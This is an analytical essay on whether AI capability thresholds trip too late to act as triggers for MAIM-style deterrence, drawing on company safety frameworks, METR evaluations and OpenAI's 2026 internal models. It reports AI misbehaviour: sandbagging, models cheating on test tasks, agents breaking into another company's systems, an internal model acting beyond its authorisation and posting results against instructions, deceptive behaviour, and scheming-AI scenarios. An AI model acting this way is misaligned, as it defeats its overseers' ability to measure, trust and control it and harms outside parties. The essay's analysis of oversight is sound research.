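# Model capability thresholds as lagging indicators of a destabilizing AI project

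## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that triggers a response when an AI model reaches it. AI companies use such thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Some writers on AI and national security want a trigger for states, so that one state would watch a rival's AI development and move against it if the rival came close to a system that could overturn the balance of power. One line of argument holds that capability thresholds suit this purpose badly because they would trigger a response too late. On this view, by the time a test shows what a model can do, its developer may already be using it to build the next one, and that continuing work shifts power more than any single model does. In economic terms, such a threshold is a lagging indicator, a sign that appears after the event it should warn of, as unemployment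 tends to rise after a recession has begun, whereas a leading indicator appears before the event.

The argument comes from a debate about deterrence that began in March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training models.

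### Deterrence by sabotage

In the podcast transcript *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks describes superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than the world's experts at virtually every intellectual task, including weapons research and AI research. If only one state had it, that state might find a way around its rivals' nuclear forces, and the rivals would have little reason to trust a promise not to try. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including the state's allies. Other governments therefore have a motive to stop the project whether it is going well or badly.

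Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that echoes nuclear-age Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD). Each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. The proposal is partly a forecast and partly a set of recommendations. The op-ed that accompanied the paper, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that MAIM will become the default once governments grasp what is at stake. The recommendations are meant to make that situation less dangerous, and include agreed ladders of escalation, data centres far from cities, and inspections.

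The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of the scheme, describes it in the terms of deterrence theory in *Refining MAIM* (2025). In this account, the United States and China each try to deter the other from pursuing a destabilizing AI project, meaning an AI development effort that rivals believe could upset the balance of power. The threat is a "maiming attack", which can be covert sabotage, an open cyberattack, a physical strike or, at the highest level of escalation, hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

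Timing matters more under MAIM than it did under MAD. A nuclear power that notices an attack late can still strike back with its surviving weapons, and the attacker knows it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that MAIM relies on preemption, in which a state disrupts a rival's project when it comes to see the project as an imminent threat. The TIME op-ed did use the word "retaliation", which blurs this distinction. Sabotage that begins after the project has succeeded is too late to prevent that success, and by then the target may be strong enough to fend it off.

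The paper singles out intelligence recursion, or recursion for short, as the activity to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja repeat its definition, "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". A company whose engineers have AI models write most of their code is not in a recursion as long as people still run the research. It is in an improvement process, the continuing cycle in which a developer uses its current models to build better ones, with or without people directing the work. Recursion is the extreme case of that process. A fixed model is one whose weights (the numbers that training sets) no longer change, however many copies of it run at once.

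### From company safeguards to triggers between states

Capability thresholds come from company safety policy. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes their general form as an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if it has to. Sixteen developers signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the 2024 summit in Seoul, and companies have since published frameworks that tie particular thresholds to tighter information security or a pause in deployment. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the definitions in those frameworks remain largely qualitative or capability-based.

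Anthropic's older policy gives a sense of the wording. A passage that appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines a capability threshold as "a prespecified level of AI capability" that, once a model reaches it, signals a higher risk under the existing safeguards and a need to upgrade them. One threshold concerned a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Another concerned a model that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. (Anthropic replaced this text in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.)

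In the deterrence debate, a trigger is the observable event that would prompt a deterrent response. Some writers use "red line" to mean much the same thing. A state could use a capability threshold as a trigger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the example of a red line against training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability, with sabotage as the response if a rival trains one.

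Capability thresholds were designed for developers' own use. A company has the model on its own machines and can test it whenever it likes. When a threshold serves as a trigger for a rival government, that government has to learn the result from a publication, an inspector or a spy, and the two sides distrust each other.

### The argument, step by step

No published text seems to state the whole claim that capability thresholds lag behind destabilizing AI projects. Its parts lie in different places. Put together, they run as follows:

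1. A developer can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists, and it often publishes the results only when it releases the model.
2. Before then, the developer can already use the model in its own work, including AI research.
3. Power shifts between states more through continued improvement than through any one fixed model.
4. A deterring state needs time to act.

C: Therefore, a threshold on one model's measured ability trips too late to serve as a trigger.

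Developers have to wait until a model exists to test it, because nobody can forecast its abilities well enough to make testing unnecessary. For example, MIRI notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that testing a model for malicious uses takes about a week before release. He meant this as reassurance that safety testing is a small burden on companies, but it also places the test at the very end of development, which the argument depends on.

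In the same interview, in March 2025, Hendrycks said about use inside the company that models were improving rapidly "behind the scenes" and that the public saw only some of it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. According to a summary by IFP (the Institute for Progress, a think tank), their letter claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI R&D. The signatories can see internal use for themselves, but their letter is testimony rather than measurement, and they want a policy response.

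Hendrycks and Khoja express most clearly the view that improvement matters more than any one model. They write that the decisive advantage of a state far ahead in AI would be its ability to develop and field new breakthroughs faster than others, and that this matters more than any specific "superweapon". The TIME op-ed makes a related point, that automated AI research would give the first nation to have it "an expanding lead". Both passages are predictions, since no state has yet held an advantage of this kind.

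Under MAIM, a deterring state starts with quiet sabotage and escalates only if the rival carries on, so it needs enough time at each step for the rival to back down. How much time it would have is disputed. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, estimates that a recursion would take days to weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years before it produces superintelligence.

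Their essay comes closest to stating the full claim in one place. They treat recursion as the activity worth deterring, rank the speed of breakthroughs above any single weapon, and dismiss "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI at about human level in all areas) as a vacuous threshold. But they object to "AGI" because the term is too vague to shape a rival's expectations. They do not argue that tests of individual models come too late, and they think precise thresholds of any kind are optional, since a state can also deter through deliberate ambiguity and continuing dialogue. The step from their premises to the claim about lagging thresholds is a reconstruction.

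Whether the conclusion follows is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *D* be the time between a developer's first use of a model and the day a rival government learns its test results. Let *R* be the time that government needs to respond, and *T* the time between first use and the point where nobody can undo the shift in power. The threshold trips too late if

*D* + *R* > *T*.

The claims about testing and internal use imply that *D* is greater than zero, and the need for time to act implies the same of *R*, but neither establishes how large *T* is. Hendrycks, in the interview, imagined a state starting a process that might yield superintelligence "say a year later". Suppose *T* is a year and, using invented figures, *D* is three months and *R* is six. The threshold would lag behind internal use by three months, but the response would still finish with three months to spare. If *T* were six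 months, the response would finish too late. Showing that a threshold comes too late therefore requires estimates of *D*, *R* and *T*, not just evidence that it lags.

### Two complaints in one

The argument also conflates two complaints about thresholds. The first is that they signal danger too late, and the second is that they measure the level of ability when the danger lies in the rate of improvement.

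Lateness and measuring the wrong quantity call for different remedies. Developers could fix much of the lateness by testing models during training, before any internal use, and reporting the results to an inspector at once. But the tests would still measure the wrong quantity. If two companies have equally able models, and one rents its model to customers while the other uses most of its chips to run copies of its model as researchers, a test gives both the same score on the same day, even though only the second company's progress is speeding up.

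At least one company threshold did refer to a rate. Anthropic's older policy included a level called AI R&D-5, which referred to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" (roughly, how fast more computing power and better methods together improve the models). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found this quite precise quantitatively but objected that Anthropic had not indicated how it would measure it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observed that the more concrete a red line becomes, the looser its connection to the risk of an intelligence explosion, the rapid runaway in AI progress that a recursion might start. Thresholds based on levels of ability are probably popular partly because they are much easier to write down.

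### Late relative to what?

A signal is late only in relation to some event, and a deterring state might care about at least four: the developer's internal use of the model, a recursion, superintelligence, and a usable weapon. The same test result can be late for one and early for another.

A result that appears at release lags internal use whenever the developer has already used the model. It is less clear that a rival should be concerned about that use, since companies can use their own models for many ordinary purposes, and AI-assisted research with people in charge falls outside the paper's definition of recursion. A state that treated every internal use as a trigger would be threatening the whole industry.

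A recursion is different because a developer cannot hand research over to a fleet of AI systems until it has systems able to do the research. A threshold on that ability, if someone applied it promptly, could therefore be a leading indicator of a recursion. MIRI considers moving the line back to this point but doubts that it would work, partly because the relevant skills arrive as a by-product of general progress in programming. A threshold on virology has no such connection with recursion, so AI systems could cross it long before a recursion or after one.

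Superintelligence is further off still, so almost any threshold below it gives some warning, and the question is how much. For weapons, whether a threshold is crossed before the danger arises depends on the weapon. A model that can carry out a sophisticated cyberattack is already close to being a weapon, so a test that detects this ability detects a danger that already exists. Hendrycks's other examples include a good anti-ballistic missile system, which engineers would have to build from the model's design. A threshold triggered when the design became possible could come years before the working system.

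"Superintelligence Strategy" does not settle which of these events matters. MIRI notes that the paper's red line is imprecise, and quotes a later X post in which Hendrycks gives "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of one. He expects a recursion to take months and to be visible and open to disruption. The danger in that example is an activity, but the paper also refers to "destabilizing models", which places the danger in a single system. Its appendix, as MIRI reports it, describes certain "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI R&D. Autonomous R&D thus appears both as something a project does and as something a model can do. If a developer had a model with this ability but never ran it that way, a government watching for the ability would see a trigger, while one watching for the activity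 would not.

In the interview, Kevin Frazier suggested that a system superhuman at cyber operations or at creating biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM. "It would depend," Hendrycks replied. He said biological weapons appeal mainly to rogue actors, so he expected superpowers to cooperate to keep that ability from spreading, and he did not think it would necessarily give them a reason for sabotage. He thought some form of cyber ability might, and that states would not let each other attempt an intelligence explosion that could suddenly alter the balance of power. Yet earlier in the interview he had recommended talking about specific capabilities instead of "AGI" when discussing geopolitics and the timing of coordination, which is the basic argument for thresholds. If expert-level virology is a critical capability but not necessarily a reason for sabotage, the appendix cannot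 be simply a list of triggers.

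## The delay between a capability existing and being measured

A model always has a capability before a test records it. The length of the delay depends on what developers do between setting a threshold and reporting that a model has crossed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets out those steps, and the three frameworks differ a good deal.

### From a written threshold to an announcement

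Companies define most of their thresholds by what somebody could do with a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that now keeps people from developing them. The policy's footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, working on a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a government planning around its wording would have to track which version applied.

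OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber ability, High and Critical. A model is at the Critical level if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the broad goal. OpenAI was still applying this definition in September 2026.

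Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is much vaguer. A model reaches the framework's cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The non-profit SaferAI, which scored earlier frameworks from twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, objected to such language because words like "severe" aren't tied to a measurable condition. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

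Developers cannot test such definitions directly, for example by having a team build a biological weapon to find out how much a model helps, so they rely on proxies, which are tests of skills that a dangerous model would need. OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Its tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order "deep dives", such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model or studies in a real laboratory. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold below the dangerous level, which is meant to trigger before the next full assessment. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model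 has crossed a threshold, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

A proxy test is not very informative unless the testers first bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. OpenAI tests with the model's most capable settings, the best available scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps) and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Not every company is this explicit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve company policies. Seven address elicitation, and nine address how often to test.

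People then have to decide what the results mean, and two competent committees could disagree about the same scores. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment" to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the safeguards the group recommends. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk assessment. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

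The rules on announcing a result are looser still. OpenAI commits to publishing results for major deployments. Google aims to inform governments if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model that it uses only internally, it promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model significantly raises the risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. That last rule does not cover weapons, so if an internal model crossed the weapons threshold, the crossing alone would not oblige Anthropic to publish anything.

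### Four dates and what separates them

The process produces four dates: when the model becomes able to do the dangerous thing, when somebody tests the model, when the developer decides what the result means, and when the result becomes public. The delay *D* in the earlier arithmetic starts when the developer first uses the model, which can happen at any point in this sequence. *D* includes the wait for a test if the developer uses the model before testing it, but otherwise covers only the later part of the sequence.

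How long a capability goes unmeasured depends mostly on what triggers a test. Google runs its full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it checks after each round of post-training (the further training that follows a model's main run) whether the model has changed enough to need another. OpenAI tests models it plans to release and internal agents that substantially extend the frontier. If its forecasts point to severe risk during development, it can choose to test an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the unfinished model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that testing just before release comes too late and that developers should at a minimum test before widespread internal use. It also recommends forecasting capabilities before training, which would give warning before a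 capability exists, though developers cannot yet do this reliably.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes time because tests are laborious and their results are often ambiguous. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's routine of six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory this should take a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to check suspicious runs by hand, so it takes at least one to two weeks. Laboratory studies and expert attacks on a model presumably take longer. A company also has a motive to ask for more evidence before accepting a finding that would restrict its own work.

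The last gap is largely a matter of policy. METR publishes a figure once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate, and it warns that publication can come long after a measurement starts. A rival therefore cannot learn about an unreleased model from METR's public chart, however quickly METR works. The gap could be shorter for an inspector inside the company, who could learn the result on the day of the decision, or for a spy, who might learn it sooner.

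### Results that come out too low

OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving. A model whose weights don't change can fail a test in March and pass it in June with better tools. One could date the capability to March, since the weights already contained what the model needed, or to June, since nobody could have used the capability before then. A deterring state would care about the June date but might have trouble finding it, because someone other than the developer could build the better scaffold.

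Further training has a similar effect and is easier to date. OpenAI's framework notes that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than earlier methods needed, and it extends testing to minor updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. A test result therefore applies to one checkpoint, and a few weeks of further training can make it out of date.

A model might also do worse on a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a subject for research and proposes either finding a way to elicit the hidden ability or assuming a cautious upper bound in place of the measured score.

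Low results matter more because developers act on them. If a model scores below OpenAI's automated test thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. If the result is a false negative, nobody would order the slower, more thorough tests that might have corrected it.

### When the test runs out: METR's time horizon

Tests can also become too easy. The clearest example is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR would expect it to succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, not how long the model can run unattended. METR's first results put OpenAI's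 o3 at around 110 minutes and showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

To estimate the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, a simple version of the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>),

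where *k* controls how steeply success falls away. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. To locate *h* with any confidence, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, some that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly fails. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks as well, the halfway point lies beyond the end of the data, and its position depends on a handful of results and on the assumed shape of the curve.

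Since 8 May 2026, METR's time-horizon chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated by passing a task without doing it as intended. With a 40-hour working week, the figures range from about a day and a half of human work to nearly seven weeks. If a state had set its trigger at a horizon of 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it under two of METR's scoring choices and stayed well below it under the third.

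The measured horizon can also be too high. METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work because they are self-contained and a program can check the answers. METR reports that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. A 16-hour horizon is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, and a state that relied on it could raise an alarm over a model that is much less useful in practice.

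When last checked in early September 2026, METR's site showed no additions to its chart after May, and METR does not appear to have published a figure for GPT-6 Astra by early October. Longer tasks would restore the measure, but METR would have to find or write them and then pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one, while models keep improving.

### Two cases from 2026

Public records for two of the strongest models of 2026 are detailed enough to date parts of the process. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how long an independent measurement can take to reach the public, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows a developer applying its own threshold.

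| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Model able | No public date | No public date |
| Model tested | March 2026, by METR | Days before 7 August, by OpenAI |
| Result decided | No public date | 6 August ("cannot rule out" Critical); by 1 September (Critical) |
| Result public | 8 May 2026 | 7 August; 1 September |

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and added it to its chart on 8 May, between 38 and 68 days later. METR says a measurement takes at least one or two weeks, so much of the delay had another cause. Its log gives only the date of the addition, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was spent checking the results and how much was spent waiting until METR could publish them. METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for the model, and it posted its notice about unreliable measurements the same day, so outsiders learned that the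 test was no longer adequate at least five weeks after METR ran it.

The trend in time horizons gives a rough estimate of how much capabilities grow during such a wait. If the horizon of the best models doubles every *m* days, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*d*/*m*</sup> over a delay of *d* days. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow by 13% to 25% in 38 to 68 days. With a doubling time of four months, it would grow by 24% to 47%. A publication delay of a few weeks therefore leaves a rival with a slightly old picture, which would become badly misleading only if the delay lasted many months or the trend were much faster.

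Astra's record is more detailed. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests over the previous few days and expert assessments had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. Rollout to a limited set of customers began on 3 September.

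OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra had the capability to proving it, partly because one of its existing tests had stopped being useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. It also had experts direct the model at a hardened browser and operating system. A developer that runs out of hard tests has to spend time making new ones when it most needs the results.

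OpenAI has not said in its posts when a version of Astra could first do these things. Some of Astra's training was already under way when OpenAI paused it after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into another company's systems. The public record therefore includes the last three of the four dates but not the first, which matters most to the argument about lateness.

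### Treating a threshold as crossed before proof

The best reply to the claim that thresholds come late is that developers do not always wait for proof. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra on 7 August, when it had neither confirmed the danger nor ruled it out. A rival government reading the news had 27 days' notice before the rollout. It would have had two days' notice if OpenAI had waited for its formal finding.

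The frameworks allow for this kind of caution. OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination. Google builds caution into its alert thresholds, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. These cover misalignment and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not cyber ability. A threshold set well below the point of danger can give early warning even if testing takes weeks.

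Earlier warnings bring more false alarms. OpenAI says it wants tests with high precision (the share of alarms that turn out to be right) and high recall (the share of real threshold crossings that set off an alarm). A developer that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing will catch more real crossings but also flag more harmless models. The problem gets worse as new models pass more of the available tests, because a test that every new model passes cannot rule anything out. A cautious developer would then have to issue the same warning about each new model, and the warning would carry very little information.

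The Astra alarm was right, at least by OpenAI's own later judgement, but responding to it still disrupted work. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of computing jobs remained paused. On 7 August, OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work covered. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported a warning from OpenAI that the safeguards may mistake customers' legitimate activity for misuse and may interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. If Astra had turned out to be harmless, the paused work and extra monitoring would have been unnecessary.

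A company can live with costs like these. Whether a state could depends on what its response would be. Let *q* be the probability that the model really has the dangerous ability once the developer has said it cannot rule it out. Let *B* be the benefit of responding when the danger is real and *C* the cost of responding when it is not. Responding pays if

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*C*, or equivalently *q* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

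Suppose, with invented figures, that a company loses one unit through delay from a false alarm and saves 19 from a justified one. It should then restrict the model whenever *q* is above 5%. For a state whose response is sabotage, a false alarm means attacking a harmless project and risking retaliation. If that harm equals the gain from a justified attack, *q* has to exceed 50% to justify sabotage. OpenAI's statement of 7 August was a good reason for OpenAI to tighten its controls, but it gave other governments much weaker grounds for an attack. One confirmed case is also far too few to estimate *q*.

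A state can respond in less drastic ways. It could treat a precautionary statement as a reason to ask questions, demand an inspection or begin preparing, and keep sabotage for a confirmed finding. Preparing early would shorten the response time that remains after confirmation (*R* in the first section). Such a response seems the most natural use of an early and uncertain signal under MAIM's ladder of escalation.

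The signal would still depend on developers volunteering it. OpenAI published its doubts about Astra because it thought openness with the public and the security community was important, and it faced no threat of sabotage to its data centres for doing so. A developer that expected such a threat would have a strong reason to say nothing until it was sure, or to stop running tests whose results it might have to disclose.

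## Use inside the company before public release

For a deterring state, the date that matters is when a developer first uses a model, which can be weeks or months before anyone outside hears of it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from Apollo Research, calls this early use internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The report acknowledges that outsiders knew very little about the practice. OpenAI has since published enough information to date several cases, all from 2026.

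### Why a developer might use its best model privately first

Some private use is unavoidable, because somebody has to run a new model to find out what it can do. But the argument that capability thresholds lag holds only if the developer also gets valuable work out of the model during this period. The argument is stronger if the developer has reasons to extend the period.

Stix and colleagues put most weight on the research advantage. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more to its developer than to any customer. The company with the best model can also use it to build the next one sooner, which they describe as a "winner takes all" dynamic. Releasing the model would help competitors do the same, so they expect companies to cut back on outside access. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew a model from its own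 employees. *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a July 2026 news article in Transformer, quotes an employee who posts as Roon, who wrote that a "well loved system" had gone "at expense to internal acceleration". This is one social media post, but it suggests that the model had been speeding up the company's work.

A more ordinary reason to use a model internally before release is that its safeguards are unfinished. A company can watch a few hundred employees much more closely than millions of customers, so the safeguards may be adequate for internal use but not for the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in September 2026 that the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Researchers also often work with "helpful-only"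 versions, which lack the guardrails of the public product, so the internal version can be more dangerous than the one customers eventually get.

A company may also keep a model internal because it is expensive to run and chips are limited. OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of one unreleased model at the same time on a single mathematical problem, and it could hardly offer that much computing to every subscriber. But the money for chips comes mostly from customers and investors, so cost is a better reason to delay a release than to never make one.

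The last reason is secrecy. METR generally favours more openness, but notes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection against theft. A developer that announces its best unreleased model tells thieves what to look for. METR also points out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can take a product off the market, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them even if the company never uses the model again.

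### Two warnings from 2025

In January 2025, METR argued against testing AI models only before release. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars, it said, because most of the risk falls on the people who buy and drive them, but an AI model can harm people who have never used it, before anybody has bought it. METR said that outsiders could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developers did not intend, possibly during training. It compared AI developers with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which have to meet strict security rules long before they have a product.

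Stix and colleagues examine internal use in more detail through two scenarios. In one, a developer uses a scheming AI (one that covertly pursues its own goals) to help build its successors. In the other, a company uses automated research to gain, unnoticed, enough power to threaten democratic government. They recommend testing for scheming before internal use begins and having a dedicated board oversee that use. They also want developers to write a system card, the safety document that usually accompanies a release, before internal deployment and to share its contents with selected government agencies. They suggest that governments might offer energy supplies and better security in return.

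METR and Apollo argue that a model can be in use before anyone outside the company knows what it can do, which is the second step of the claim about lagging thresholds. They worry about harm to the public and, in Apollo's second scenario, to the developer's fellow citizens. Neither text is about deterrence between states, and neither draws the conclusion about rivals.

### OpenAI's unreleased models in 2026

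OpenAI had used unreleased models on hard mathematics since at least February, when its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described running one on ten research-level problems. Such tests are also research, because nobody knew the answers to some of the problems until recently.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It described the model as general-purpose and did not mention any problems with its behaviour. On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the same model had repeatedly done things its users had not authorised. OpenAI had paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access "several weeks" before the post. Employees had therefore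 used the model, lost access and regained it before the public learned of the problems. Transformer estimates that one of the incidents happened at least ten weeks before the disclosure, which means on or before 11 May, so OpenAI probably knew about that incident when it announced the proof.

In that incident the model was doing AI research. OpenAI had set it to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and posted the result on the contest's public page against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive records cite it. When another company entered Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in the contest, that model also used the idea and credited OpenAI's model. The contest is far from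 training a frontier model, but a private model made a real improvement to AI training there, and competitors found out about it by accident.

OpenAI was using GPT-6 Astra for research at least 33 days before releasing it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits its results to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model", and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) linked to the paper on 1 August. That was 5 days before OpenAI's precautionary conclusion about Astra's cyber ability and 31 days before the formal finding. The true gaps must be longer, because OpenAI needed time to check the ten results and write them up.

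On 3 September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced Astra to the public as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", OpenAI was already using a stronger one internally. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new model since 28 August that was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". On 1 September it set copies of this model to work on several famous open problems. About 88 hours later, on 5 September, a group of them arrived at a solution to a roughly 90-year-old question about whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. OpenAI announced the solution on 8 September.

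The model behind this result appears to be the one that produced 722 mathematical manuscripts published in October. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* connects the two. The newer model is not the one from May, which was in use more than three months before the newer one began training. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI was working towards a release but had given no date. By then the newer model had been in use for at least a month without being released.

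Not all of these results are settled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge-led team found that the computer-checked version of the fluid proof does not match the accompanying paper, although the team's leader thinks the checked version is probably sound. The article also reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of the mathematics of particle physics, but withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists examined them. Outsiders can therefore learn that a private model has done something remarkable without being able to check it.

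GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of case because OpenAI cancelled its release on 28 September, having planned to launch it in October. According to Rai, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes the decision to the model's failure to meet OpenAI's safety standards. The reports cover testing, so they do not establish that employees relied on the model in their daily work. But after cancelling a release, a developer can still run the model and build a successor from the same base model (the network before its final rounds of training). OpenAI had a successor on sale on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported,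 even though it had briefly paused training of its most capable systems in between.

| Model | At work by | What outsiders learned, and when | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon model | About 11 May | Proof, 20 May; unwanted behaviour, 20 July | Still internal on 20 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August | Ten results, 1 August; possible Critical level, 7 August | 3 September |
| Fluid-equations model | 1 September | Proof, 8 September | No date given in October |
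| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public date | Failed safety standards, 28 September | Cancelled |

The dates in the second column are the latest possible ones, since OpenAI has not published when its staff first used any of these models. All four cases come from a single company that chose to publish them. They show that useful private work happens before release, but not how common it is or what other developers have kept to themselves.

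### How the warnings have held up

Later events support METR's warning about unintended goals. Besides the behaviour OpenAI disclosed on 20 July, unreleased models caused harm outside the company in the same month. METR's other two routes to harm, theft and misuse by employees, played no part in these cases but remain plausible. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that AI research agents inside a company have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. They add that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

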